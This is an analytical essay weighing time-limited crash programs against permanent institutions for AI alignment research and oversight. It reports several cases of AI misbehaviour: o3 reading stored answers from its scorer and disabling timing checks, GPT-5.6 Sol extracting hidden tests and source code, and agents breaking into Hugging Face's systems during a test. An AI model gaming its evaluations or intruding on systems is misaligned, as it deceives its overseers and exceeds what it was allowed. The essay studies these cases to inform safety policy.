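# Crash research programs versus permanent standing institutions for AI alignment

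## Two kinds of organization for one problem

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. People who worry about advanced AI disagree about what kind of organization should do this work. Some want a concentrated, time-limited effort like the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Others want permanent bodies like computer emergency response teams, disease-control agencies or aviation regulators. A third group would start with a time-limited program and turn it into a permanent body, or the reverse.

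### What goes wrong without alignment

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. A scoring program would time the kernel and compare its output with the correct answer. The model wrote code that searched the running scoring program for the stored answer and returned it without computing anything. The code also switched off the step that made the timing accurate, so the kernel seemed to run almost infinitely fast. When the testers asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

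Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, including exploiting the scorer. On another task, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs after METR added instructions not to. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

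None of this did any harm. METR found reward hacking in only 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one large set of software tasks, though in every run on one research task, and called the behavior fairly benign because people could spot it so easily. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats cases like this as much less serious than the worst kind of misalignment, a lasting objective incompatible with human control, which no study has demonstrated in a deployed model. The worry is what the same tendency would do in systems whose work people can no longer check.

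Organizations that fund alignment often define their work a little more broadly than the word suggests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded as the AI Safety Institute, pays outside researchers to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and to stop systems from carrying out such actions when they do attempt them. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out both aims. Only the first is alignment in the strict sense, but the same people tend to work on both.

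### A project that ends and a body that does not

A crash program is a research effort with one stated goal, a deadline or end condition, and exceptional funding and authority while it lasts. The word "crash" comes from the submariner's crash dive. By 1940 American military laboratories were using it for radar sets that they built outside normal procurement channels. The sponsor of a crash program still pays more and skips steps to get the result sooner.

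A standing institution is a body with a continuing mandate, regular funding and career staff, and no planned end.

An end condition is the observable result by which a program's managers know that the work is done. It differs from a deadline because a program can reach its deadline without meeting its end condition. This could realistically happen to an alignment program, because the date that matters to most proponents is the arrival of much more capable AI, which the program does not control.

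Organization theorists have studied this contrast, mostly in settings such as construction firms and film crews. In *A theory of the temporary organization*, Lundin and Söderholm (1995) criticized their field for assuming that organizations were or should be permanent, and set out to supply a theory of temporary ones. Bakker, DeFillippi and colleagues (2016) argue in *Temporary Organizing* that "temporary" should mean that the founders fixed the duration at the outset, whether short or long, and "permanent" should mean only that they left it open. Because both words describe intentions on this usage, a twelve-year program with a closing date is temporary, while an agency founded without one is permanent even if it loses its budget after two years. Actual lifespans often differ greatly from what the founders agreed, which is one reason the historical record needs careful reading.

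Each form of organization fits a different view of the problem. If alignment has a solution, meaning a method that would make advanced systems reliably do what people intend, then it makes sense to gather the best researchers, give them what they need, and disband the group once they have found it. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) takes this view. It proposes a "San Francisco Project" to solve the technical problem of building safe AI before anyone creates artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Much of the argument depends on that deadline, because if a solution is worth having only by a certain date, an organization that would reach it ten years later at half the price is no use.

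If instead each new generation of systems reopens the problem, the organization has to be permanent, because no single result would be a reason to close it. The reward-hacking record gives this view some support. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that came out about a year after METR's report on o3, and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, Sol sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in one case extracted hidden source code that held information about the expected answer. Developers had a commercial reason to fix this, since customers do not want code that only appears to work, but the problem remained a year after the o3 report. This is weaker evidence for permanence than it may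 look, because it shows only that nobody had found a general remedy by mid-2026. A proponent of a crash program could reply that nobody had searched seriously enough for one.

Another argument for permanent institutions does not depend on the technical problem recurring. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Stephen Casper (2025) thinks it more likely than not that current alignment methods are already good enough for safety. He compares AI to nuclear technology, which produces energy or destroys cities depending on what its users want. Engineers have more or less solved "nuclear alignment", but the danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons. If AI spreads as earlier technologies did, some of the people who control it will be reckless or malicious, and a perfectly obedient system will not protect against them. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai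 and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the technical side. They argue that once AI systems act as agents among people and other systems, alignment depends on where the model operates as well as on the model itself. If so, a new setting could reopen the question of whether a model is aligned, even if the model has not changed.

These arguments are easy to confuse because they recommend the same kind of organization, but they would fail for different reasons. A durable technical solution would remove the need for an organization that exists because the problem keeps coming back, without affecting Casper's argument.

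Readers of Casper's essay objected to the word "neverending". One commenter expected a pivotal period of "at most a few decades", after which systems much more capable than people will have changed human institutions so much that today's coordination problems no longer matter. On that view the task will end, but it could last far longer than anyone proposes to run a crash program. In an earlier post, Casper had written that ending the acute period of AI risk would take a regime for governing transformative AI that is exclusive, benevolent, stable and successful at alignment. Only the last of these conditions is a research result, so a research program could meet it and finish its work while the danger continued.

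The table sets the two forms side by side. The entries describe what is typical, and later sections test several of them against cases.

| | Crash program | Standing institution |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | One stated goal | A continuing duty, such as testing, licensing or keeping watch |
| End condition | An observable result, sometimes with a deadline as well | None; the body lasts until a government or funder closes it |
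| Budget | Exceptional and fast, for the life of the program | Regular and usually smaller in any one year, with periodic renewal |
| Legal authority | Special powers, or exemption from ordinary procedure, while the emergency lasts | Lasting powers under a statute or charter, with ordinary procedure and a right of appeal |
| Staffing | Specialists who leave other jobs and expect to go back to them | Career staff who train their successors |
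| Main product | A method, a device or a demonstration that something works | A repeated service: tests, standards, warnings, investigations |
| Typical way of failing | Misses the deadline, or closes with the problem half solved and the team scattered | Settles into routine, falls behind the technology, or grows too close to the industry it watches |

Few real organizations are wholly temporary or wholly permanent. Bakker and colleagues point out that a permanent organization can do most of its business through time-limited projects, or can keep a permanent structure and fill it with people on short contracts. In *Temporary and permanent aspects of project organizing*, Nilsson Vestola, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) studied road maintenance in Sweden, which public authorities once did continuously with their own staff. Since the 1990s the authorities have put the work out to competition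 in fixed-term contracts and run each contract as a project. The infrastructure lasts some 80 to 120 years, so maintaining it is still a permanent task even though the work is now organized in temporary projects. The researchers warn that managers who overlook the permanent side will run such projects badly. UK AISI's grants for alignment research have a somewhat similar structure, in which a government institute pays for outside projects.

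### Research, oversight and response

Much of the disagreement looks different once one asks what the organization is supposed to do. Research means finding methods, such as a way to train a model so that it has no tendency to cheat. Oversight means checking, ideally before release, whether developers use those methods and whether a given model passes its tests. Response means finding out what happened when a system in use does something harmful, containing the damage, and warning others who run the same system.

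Another commenter on Casper's essay illustrated the division with an example from biology. Laboratories have invented very strict containment for dangerous pathogens, known as biosafety level 4, but some still handle potential pandemic viruses under much weaker precautions. That does not mean inventing the strict containment was a waste of time. The commenter wanted one group to invent such protections and make them cheap and easy to use, another to press laboratories to adopt them, and others to argue against the riskiest experiments and to stop bioterrorists.

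Proposals for crash programs are usually about research, while proposals for standing bodies are usually about oversight and response. Casper's priorities for the field are government capacity, transparency and accountability, and disaster preparedness, none of which is a search for an alignment method. He says he does not oppose alignment solutions, but he objects that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, give them more attention than their usefulness warrants. His disagreement with advocates of a Manhattan Project is therefore partly about which task matters most, and in principle both sides could get what they want.

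The sorting is imperfect, and the best-known proposal shows why. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Samuel Hammond gives his project five functions. It would:

- bring the leaders of the top AI companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols;
- speed up the construction of secure, government-owned data centers with no connection to outside networks;
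- compel the companies to collaborate on alignment research, and to train and test risky models in those secure facilities;
- give outside scientists the means to study the insides of large models;
- provide a cloud platform on which the government can train models for its own needs.

Hammond's plan has the money and urgency of a crash program, but also some of the workload of a standing institution, because it includes a good deal of oversight as well as research. Hammond would sort AI development into green, orange and red tiers of risk. Companies doing orange work would have to disclose it confidentially and submit to safety tests and outside audits, and he expects the thresholds to move as training methods improve. This is regulatory work with no natural end. Hammond states no end condition for the project as a whole, and none of its five functions is to respond to incidents.

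Research also does not have to be a sprint. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) separate the tasks more carefully. They assign safety research to an "AI Safety Project", and standards, help with implementing them and possibly compliance monitoring to a separate governance organization. Their models for the research body are CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment, neither of which is a crash program. They also warn that any separate research body, however long it lasts, may draw safety researchers away from the companies that have the most advanced systems, and that those companies may not give it enough access to their models. Accident response, the task that proposals of this kind most often leave unassigned, appears in a footnote as another subject for research.

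*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) likewise separates risk assessment from the development of trustworthy systems. It treats both as research priorities, and rightly, because oversight of AI still lacks settled methods. For example, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and counted the flagged runs as failures, it estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 11.3 hours. When it counted those runs as successes, the estimate exceeded the range in which METR considers its test reliable. Aircraft engine inspectors do not normally face such a choice. METR also had no legal power of inspection. OpenAI provided the access, and its communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

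Agreement on the task would therefore narrow the dispute but not end it, because people who want the same research done still disagree about who should do it and for how long. Four questions divide them. Does concentrated effort speed up alignment research, or are there steps that more money and people can't speed up? Can anyone finish the work, and would they know when they had? Which kind of organization keeps its funding after public attention moves on? And which keeps its people, along with the working skill that is lost when a team breaks up?

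## The case for a crash program

The argument for a crash program has four premises:

1. AI systems that would do catastrophic harm if misaligned may arrive within years.
2. Companies underfund safety research that does not pay.
3. Government moves too slowly when it follows ordinary procedure.
4. Concentrated efforts have met hard technical deadlines before.

If all four premises are true, whoever has enough money and authority should start a large alignment effort now and keep it outside the usual channels. Few proponents argue for every premise, and different proponents emphasize different ones.

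### Where proponents put the weight

The San Francisco Project essay in Salon relies most on the premise that time is short, as does *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. In September 2026, people inside AI companies gave this premise new support. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the developer Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. He considers the risk from current models low, but worries that companies will hand AI development over to AI systems, which could then improve faster than people can follow.

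Some proponents favor a crash program even if superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, is years away. Byrd (2024), in *A+AI*, infers from two leading researchers' estimates that it is unlikely before about 2028, but he wants a crash project to start at once because nobody knows how to achieve alignment or even how to define it.

Samuel Hammond's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation makes the most specific argument about underfunding. His example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The work is labor-intensive, few researchers have unrestricted access to large models, and fewer still can afford the computing for extensive tests. OpenAI once used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the much older GPT-2. Only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for at least 80 percent of a neuron's behavior. Developers might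 be able to build models that are easier to understand, but these would perform worse for the same money, and no company is eager to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on them.

This premise covers only unprofitable research, so it leaves out much of the work on reward hacking. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Trump can make AI safe*, the entrepreneur Judd Rosenblatt argues for a crash program, but he also says that the best alignment research makes systems more capable. If he is right, the premise is weaker still, because companies would profit from funding much of that research themselves. The case for public money would then cover only the ideas that investors consider too unlikely to succeed.

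Hammond also relies heavily on the slowness of government. He first made his case in Politico's *We need a Manhattan Project for AI safety*, and he argues that policymakers have no time for a "drawn-out interagency process" or for notice and comment, in which a US agency publishes a draft rule and takes objections before finalizing it. Events in 2026 mostly support him. In September, Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that dozens of lawmakers had new proposals but that a gridlocked Congress showed little sign of passing any. In December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described an uphill battle.

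A crash program also needs Congress, which would have to appropriate the money. Hammond wants to compel companies to take part, and that requires legal authority. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a president might find this authority in the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, but notes that experts disagree about how much the law allows. A proponent could answer that research funding is easier to agree on than rules, since one obstacle to rules in Congress is disagreement about what limits to set. That seems plausible, though nobody has tested it with a bill of this size.

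Advocates offer the least argument for the historical premise. The Salon essay notes that scientists in Chicago produced the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942 and that the first bomb test followed in July 1945. Hammond says he uses the analogy because the Manhattan Project set out to master a dangerous technology rather than slow it down, and adds that the short time left calls for similar speed and decisiveness. Neither author shows that alignment resembles bomb-building in the ways that made such speed possible.

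### What the money would buy

The proposals differ most in what they assume is scarce. Hammond thinks powerful models to experiment on are scarce. Most of his five functions and his green and orange tiers would organize work that companies already do. The more unusual red tier covers training runs so large that the government would allow them only in its own secured data centers. Companies would work there on a shared plan for creating and testing the most powerful models to date, and the Department of Energy or another civilian agency would supervise them.

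Hammond wants the government to pay for models "far more powerful than what is currently economical", because he sees no other way to learn what such models can do years before companies sell them. Researchers would test these models to their limits to look for deception or power-seeking. The researchers would also deliberately train some models to behave badly, which he considers too risky for a private company.

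Hammond's cost comparison supports this plan. The upper estimate for training GPT-4 was $200 million, while the Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's dollars, which Hammond calls a sixth of what the United States lost to unemployment-insurance fraud during the pandemic. So in 2023, a few billion dollars would have bought training runs that no company could justify. But Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that training a model might cost $100 billion by 2027, about four times Hammond's figure for the entire Manhattan Project. Even if the actual cost is much lower, a government can no longer get years ahead of the market for a few billion. Hammond's plan to give outside scientists access to large models avoids this problem because it does not require the government to outspend anyone.

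Hammond admits that such a project might create a superintelligence by accident, but he would rather find out under controlled conditions. He reasons that if alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe, either everybody is "dead anyway" or the project will produce solid grounds for shutting it down. The "dead anyway" argument works only if somebody else would build the same system regardless, which Hammond believes. If governments could slow development, the project could cause the disaster that he wants it to study.

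Salon's essay and Rosenblatt's commentary treat good ideas as the scarce resource. The Salon author, a sociologist and statistician, considers a pause in AI development politically infeasible because of the profits at stake and the difficulty of regulating software, and so wants to raise spending on safety instead. The San Francisco Project could be a single facility, cut off from outside networks, that houses researchers and their computers. It could instead make large grants to university laboratories or offer cash prizes, perhaps including $1 billion for an end-to-end solution to alignment. With a prize, the sponsor need not pick a method in advance and pays nothing for failure. But a prize requires judges who can recognize a solution, and it doesn't help a team that needs expensive computing before it has anything to show.

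In a January 2025 commentary addressed to the incoming Trump administration, Rosenblatt asks the government to fund many "neglected, moonshot approaches" at the same time. If twenty approaches each have an independent 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Running them in parallel matters because a deadline leaves no time to try them in turn. But the figure falls quickly if the approaches share a mistaken assumption, and a success is of little use if nobody can tell which approach worked. Rosenblatt does not specify a budget or a test for success.

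Byrd notes that the Manhattan Project employed about 40,500 people at its peak, excluding construction workers, and thinks an AI project would need many thousands of researchers, perhaps tens of thousands. He bases his target on a request by Yoshua Bengio and other scientists that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics, which he treats as roughly one safety researcher for every two others. Starting from an estimate of one for every 30, he concludes that the world needs at least 15 times as many safety researchers.

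Byrd's own rough count implies a much bigger expansion. He estimates that the field has about 500 safety researchers and 50,000 to 100,000 others. One safety researcher for every two others would mean 25,000 to 50,000 safety researchers, or 50 to 100 times as many as he counted. These numbers are based on estimates from 2022 and treat a share of the budget as a share of the staff, so they indicate little more than the order of magnitude. Byrd finds it hard to take seriously a call by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for hundreds of thousands of safety researchers.

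Byrd would put the project under international control, possibly through the network of national AI safety institutes. He does not think it belongs in the US government's center for testing frontier AI, then called the US AI Safety Institute and now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center answers to one country, and its parent agency mainly sets standards.

The $100 million grants post avoids the hiring problem by buying automated labor. Its author wants funders to spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two to three years, and doubts that higher salaries and faster-growing organizations could absorb such sums. The alternative is to pay for AI systems that do safety research at scale. A funder would release the money in stages:

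- **$5 million for one year.** A team builds an automated research pipeline and plots the money it spends against some measure of safety. About $3 million goes on computing.
- **$14 million.** If the plot convinces both sides, the team extends it with more spending, to see whether returns diminish.
- **$108 million.** If they do not diminish much, the funder pays for a run about ten times larger, possibly only a few months later.

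After that, the team would publish the method and help developers adopt it. About $113 million of the $127 million total would go to running the pipeline, and most of the rest to people.

The proposal's weak point is its measure of progress. One suggestion in the post is to count the distinct, egregiously misaligned "features", or internal concepts, that an automated search finds in a model. A commenter objected that even an aligned model will contain such features, because it has to recognize terrible behavior. A pipeline that optimizes the count could also raise it without making any model safer, the same failure as reward hacking but in the research program. The author concedes that this may happen and would treat it as a reason to end the grant, which is sensible if the funder notices in time.

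The author is also most confident about tasks other than alignment in the strict sense. The post calls monitoring and control (catching and blocking a model's bad actions) "the most obvious cases", and discloses that Apollo is building a product around this work. The author calls automated conceptual research on alignment the "holy grail" but expects many grants for it to fail early, because current models are poor at it.

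The table compares the five proposals, including what each would accept as the end of the work.

| Proposal | Premise it depends on most | What it would buy | Size | End condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | Companies will not pay, and government is slow | Very powerful models in secured government sites | Several billion dollars for training | None stated |
| Salon | Little time remains | A facility, university grants or prizes | Larger than the Manhattan Project in ambition; perhaps a $1 billion prize | A technical solution before AGI |
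| Las Vegas Review-Journal | Little time remains | Many unconventional approaches at once | No figure | "Solving alignment", with no test |
| Byrd | Too few people work on safety | Researchers under international control | Thousands to tens of thousands of people | None; several goals, from alignment to detecting deepfakes |
| *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* | Little time remains | Automated research labor | $1 billion to $50 billion a year | A milestone for each grant, none for the whole |

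Existing programs are far smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million and raised the total to £27 million when it announced its first 60 grants. In the United States, the military's research agency, DARPA, runs AI Forge, which invites university researchers to work on resistance to attack and on human control of more capable systems. Its managers will revisit the research challenges every six months, which is fast for a government program. But DARPA's stated hypothesis is that the research will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, so the program could succeed without solving alignment by any particular date.

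### What people asked for in late 2026

The urgency behind these proposals grew during 2026, but prominent requests took a different form. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, which *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints in full. The employees wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that work. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

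The signatories accept the premise about time but draw a different conclusion. A crash program is meant to finish alignment before the deadline, while pacing tools would let governments and companies postpone the deadline. Each would make the other more useful, since extra months help more when a program has a plan for using them. But if pacing worked well enough, there would be much less reason to pay extra for a crash program.

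*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress in early December. All three would create a new body in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would give the government power to block dangerous models. The same newsletter reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The executive branch can evidently set short deadlines while legislation is pending, which is some evidence against the premise that only a crash program moves quickly. But hiring an auditor is much easier than solving a research problem.

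### Programs to align AI and programs to build it first

Some of the confusion about a "Manhattan Project for AI" arises because people use the phrase for two things. In October 2024, Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, observed that many were asking whether the government should launch one either to advance AI or to constrain its development with guardrails. A month later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a program for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. In March 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of the AI race as the "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). The commission and Wright were calling for the US to build AI before a rival does, which a government could do without learning anything about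 alignment.

There is a reasonable argument for combining capabilities and alignment research. Researchers cannot study the behavior of models that do not exist, and methods that work on weak models may fail on strong ones. Hammond wants the government to train large models for this reason. Rosenblatt goes further and ends his commentary by asking for a project that prioritizes the two together.

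The most important thing lost in the merger is the end condition. A program to build AGI finishes when the system works, whereas a program to align AI finishes when its researchers can show that systems reliably do what people intend. A combined program can meet the first condition without meeting the second, and its managers will then have strong reasons to announce success. The Salon author insisted that the San Francisco Project stay "laser-focused on safety and alignment" so that it would not become another force for advancing capabilities.

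The merger also makes the program harder to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development, but asks how it could do so less dangerously. She wants the project's leaders to keep measuring how hard alignment is. If methods for reducing reward hacking and deception keep working as models grow, that is evidence that the problem is manageable. If they don't, the leaders should be able to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly. To make this possible, she proposes a board authorized by Congress to refuse new training runs, thresholds that halt development, and a protected channel for technical staff to dissent. A program that only did alignment research on existing models would have much less need for these safeguards.

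The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, put the point more strongly in its response to the Commission's proposal, writing that in a competitive race "there will be no opportunity" to solve alignment. That is an overstatement, because a country with a comfortable lead could spend part of it on safety. But the people running a program meant to win would have to justify every month they gave up.

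### Why some prefer Apollo as the model

Chessen, a former diplomat now at the RAND Corporation, and Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, accept that the United States may want a national AGI project but think the Commission chose the wrong model. By their estimate, the Manhattan and Apollo programs each used about 0.4 percent of US output a year, equal to $100 billion a year today. Hammond's $24 billion is the Manhattan Project's total cost, adjusted only for inflation. Chessen and Martell care about how the two programs related to the rest of society. The military ran the Manhattan Project in secret to build one weapon, whereas Apollo was public and civilian, and people found other uses for its guidance and propulsion technology.

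Their main reason is public trust. They note that nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but still lost public confidence, partly because people associated it with weapons. They argue that secret AGI development would invite the same suspicion and concentrate power in a few hands. They also expect AGI to be useful across the whole economy rather than to be a "wonder weapon", so the country that applies it best will gain more than the country that invents it.

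The proposal for an Apollo-style program has a gap as an argument about alignment, because safety and security research is only one of its seven strands. The others include AI education, civilian applications, a national data infrastructure and more electricity. The proposal justifies the safety and security research largely by the need to protect expensive models from theft and to keep the public willing to use AI. Apollo had a goal that anyone could see NASA meet, but the seven strands share no such goal, and most of them would continue indefinitely.

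Parts of the argument do carry over. Outside scientists could check the results of an open alignment program more easily than those of a secret one. Chessen and Martell, like Rosenblatt, would also fund technical approaches that companies neglect. But openness is risky if the research involves models that are dangerous to release, which is why Hammond wants to keep part of his data centers top secret.

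### Do researchers agree on the goal?

The Manhattan Project's leaders knew what they were trying to build, but critics say nobody can specify an aligned AI system in the same way. Divyansh Kaushik and Matt Korda's 2023 Vox article, *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, argues that nuclear weapons are a specific class of technology with one function, while AI ranges from social media algorithms to medical diagnostics. Byrd quotes their claim that ten thousand researchers have "ten thousand different ideas" about what AI safety means and how to achieve it. Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges* similarly argues that building toward a specific goal does not work without a clear target, and that AI safety lacks agreed measurements of what should cause concern.

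Byrd agrees that this is partly true but does not consider it fatal. He would start with a relatively small team, including philosophers, to work out what the project should do, and then expand it quickly. This is a reasonable plan, but it gives up some of the speed that justified a crash program. The small team might take years or fail to agree, and no amount of money can rule that out. Byrd makes the task harder by adding better watermarks and deepfake detection to the list of possible goals.

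Another reply is a portfolio, in which researchers who disagree about methods each try their own. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for every research agenda, with teams merging when one direction looks especially promising. This answers only half of the objection, because researchers still need some agreement on what would count as success to know which teams to merge. Such agreement may be possible for narrow problems. The tests that showed o3 returning a stored answer gave a clear result, and a program could aim to eliminate that behavior. But researchers dispute whether eliminating it would amount to alignment.

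### Could a national project start a race?

A government that gathers its best researchers and largest computers in guarded facilities gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objected to such a project in The Economist in March 2025, in an article the center announced as *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI* (2025). Earlier that month, he had joined Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI in warning that a Manhattan Project approach could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* argues from the political left that such a project would put national rivalry ahead of open science.

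Chessen and Martell add that the United States might lose a race, which would reward whoever can build power stations and data centers fastest. They note that China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was expanding its power generation five times as fast as the United States. American export controls on advanced chips only partly offset this advantage.

Defenders of an alignment program can reply that these warnings concern projects to build superintelligence. A method for making AI do what its users intend does not threaten a rival in the same way, and a government could publish it or develop it jointly. This is a good defense of the university grants and prizes proposed in Salon, and of Byrd's project under international control. It does little to defend Hammond's plan, because a foreign government would see secret American facilities training the world's most powerful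 models and could not verify their purpose. Rosenblatt can hardly use the reply at all, since he promises that solving alignment first will bring America "lasting technological dominance".

Even an open program would have some trouble with spillover, because publication reassures rivals but also gives them any capability advances the research produces. The $100 million grants post expresses uncertainty about how much more automated alignment research would help safety than capabilities. It suggests that recipients should be careful about what they publish and willing to shut down a project if it speeds up capabilities more than alignment.

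## The case for permanent institutions

A crash program is justified only if the method it produces would remove most of the danger. People who want permanent institutions doubt that it would, for three reasons. Stephen Casper expects people to keep misusing AI however obedient it becomes. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody can align AI systems once and for all because the systems and their users keep changing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, say a model's safety depends on where and how people use it.

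Each of these claims could be true without the others. The systems would still change even if every user meant well, and a model that never changed could still be safe in one setting and dangerous in another.

### Misuse would outlast a technical solution

Casper starts from a world in which AI has become highly transformative and humanity has survived. In that world, either a small coalition controls the technology everywhere or the technology spreads. He considers global control unlikely because power is embedded in complex structures that are hard to overthrow, and because a group that could dominate the world might still not do so. Nuclear weapons might have allowed such control in the 1940s, but no country achieved it.

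He then argues that a disaster could come from the combined effect of many ordinary decisions or from the choices of identifiable people, whether by pure accident, deliberate attack or something in between. Alignment would be enough for safety only if the combined effects were never catastrophic and the people in control were always benevolent and responsible. He thinks some developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless once the technology has spread. He also concludes from the history of war and engineering disasters that a catastrophe is very unlikely to begin with people who were following the best safety practices of their time. A technical solution to alignment would therefore leave most of the risk in place.

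Casper's nuclear comparison illustrates the same point, because warheads that work as intended are still dangerous. In a June 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he added that the 1960s were an especially dangerous decade, but surviving them did not make the world safe from nuclear war.

The comparison with nuclear weapons supports Casper less well on spread. About eighty years after the first bomb, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because the materials are hard to make and partly because governments set up treaties and inspections. This is a good argument for permanent institutions, but it also suggests that spread is less inevitable than Casper thinks.

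His evidence from AI is more direct. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, an image generator, through a closed interface. The company had filtered the training data, and it banned accounts that broke its rules. Casper, who studies sexual deepfakes, told Shapira that he has never found an online community that consistently used DALL-E 2 to make them. Four months after DALL-E 2 came out, another developer released Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download. Its training data included a lot of pornography. Other people then built better models and wrote guides, and by 2026 it was easy to make a fake nude of a real person. OpenAI's safeguards had worked for DALL-E 2, but they did very little to make other image generators safe.

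A four-month lead is short, and the lead would probably be longer for models that cost billions of dollars to train. But the developer of Stable Diffusion could also have filtered its data, so the case shows that people can have a technical solution and not use it.

Casper draws the same lesson from three more recent failures. A ChatGPT model flattered users so much that it sometimes coached them toward suicide, xAI's model Grok praised Hitler, and Grok also undressed people in photographs on request. He says researchers already understood how to avoid such failures by the end of 2023. For every catastrophe that a well-meaning developer causes while following best practice, he expects 10 or 100 from people who ignore best practice or want to do harm. Three incidents can't establish that ratio, especially since none was a catastrophe and the most common kinds of small-scale failure may not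 matter most at large scale.

An institution built on this view would resemble a police force more than a laboratory. Just as a city does not expect to abolish crime, Casper does not expect to prevent every AI disaster, and would settle for making disasters rarer and "more endurable". He therefore prioritizes enough government capacity to notice what developers are doing, enough transparency and accountability to make them answer for it, and plans for the disasters that happen anyway.

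An incident in July 2026 showed how little of this preparedness exists. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had carried out the attack during an internal test. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the case to argue for better information-sharing requirements. Enforcing such requirements takes a body that outlasts any one incident. Preparedness also needs research. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's 2026 consensus paper lists incident response and the monitoring of AI in use among its research priorities.

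### Alignment as a condition to maintain

The Forum post compares expecting a solution to alignment with expecting a paper titled "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability". Nations break alliances when their priorities change, central banks keep adjusting to new conditions, and parents never finish adapting to a growing child. The post argues that people's relations with AGI will need the same constant attention and will be harder to manage, because AGI will be smarter, faster and more numerous than the people trying to keep it aligned.

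The author also asks whose wishes an AI should follow. Individual users may want to do harm, shareholders want profit, and majorities can oppress minorities. Developers are a small and unrepresentative group, and philosophers have not found an objective morality that an engineer could specify. OpenAI ran into part of this problem in 2025, when it withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o. Users' positive feedback had helped make the updated model excessively flattering, and many users rated that version highly.

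One commenter replied that an automated system generally competent at managing, maintaining and negotiating would itself be the solution. This is a fair answer to the claim that the idea of a solution is confused, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know that the system was maintaining the right thing. The post raises the same difficulty about asking AGI to discover the correct morality, because people who couldn't check the answer would have to assume that the AGI was already aligned.

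The analogies also fit some kinds of alignment better than others. Spouses have to renegotiate because each has their own aims, but an AI that reliably did what its users intended would follow their intentions as these changed, without any new research. Users would still have conflicts with each other and with everybody else. Settling those conflicts is permanent work, but for legislatures, courts and regulators. A permanent research body is necessary only if old alignment methods keep failing on new systems. The rise in cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that they might. The author does not oppose alignment research, and wants researchers to find the best techniques they can.

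### Safe in one setting, dangerous in another

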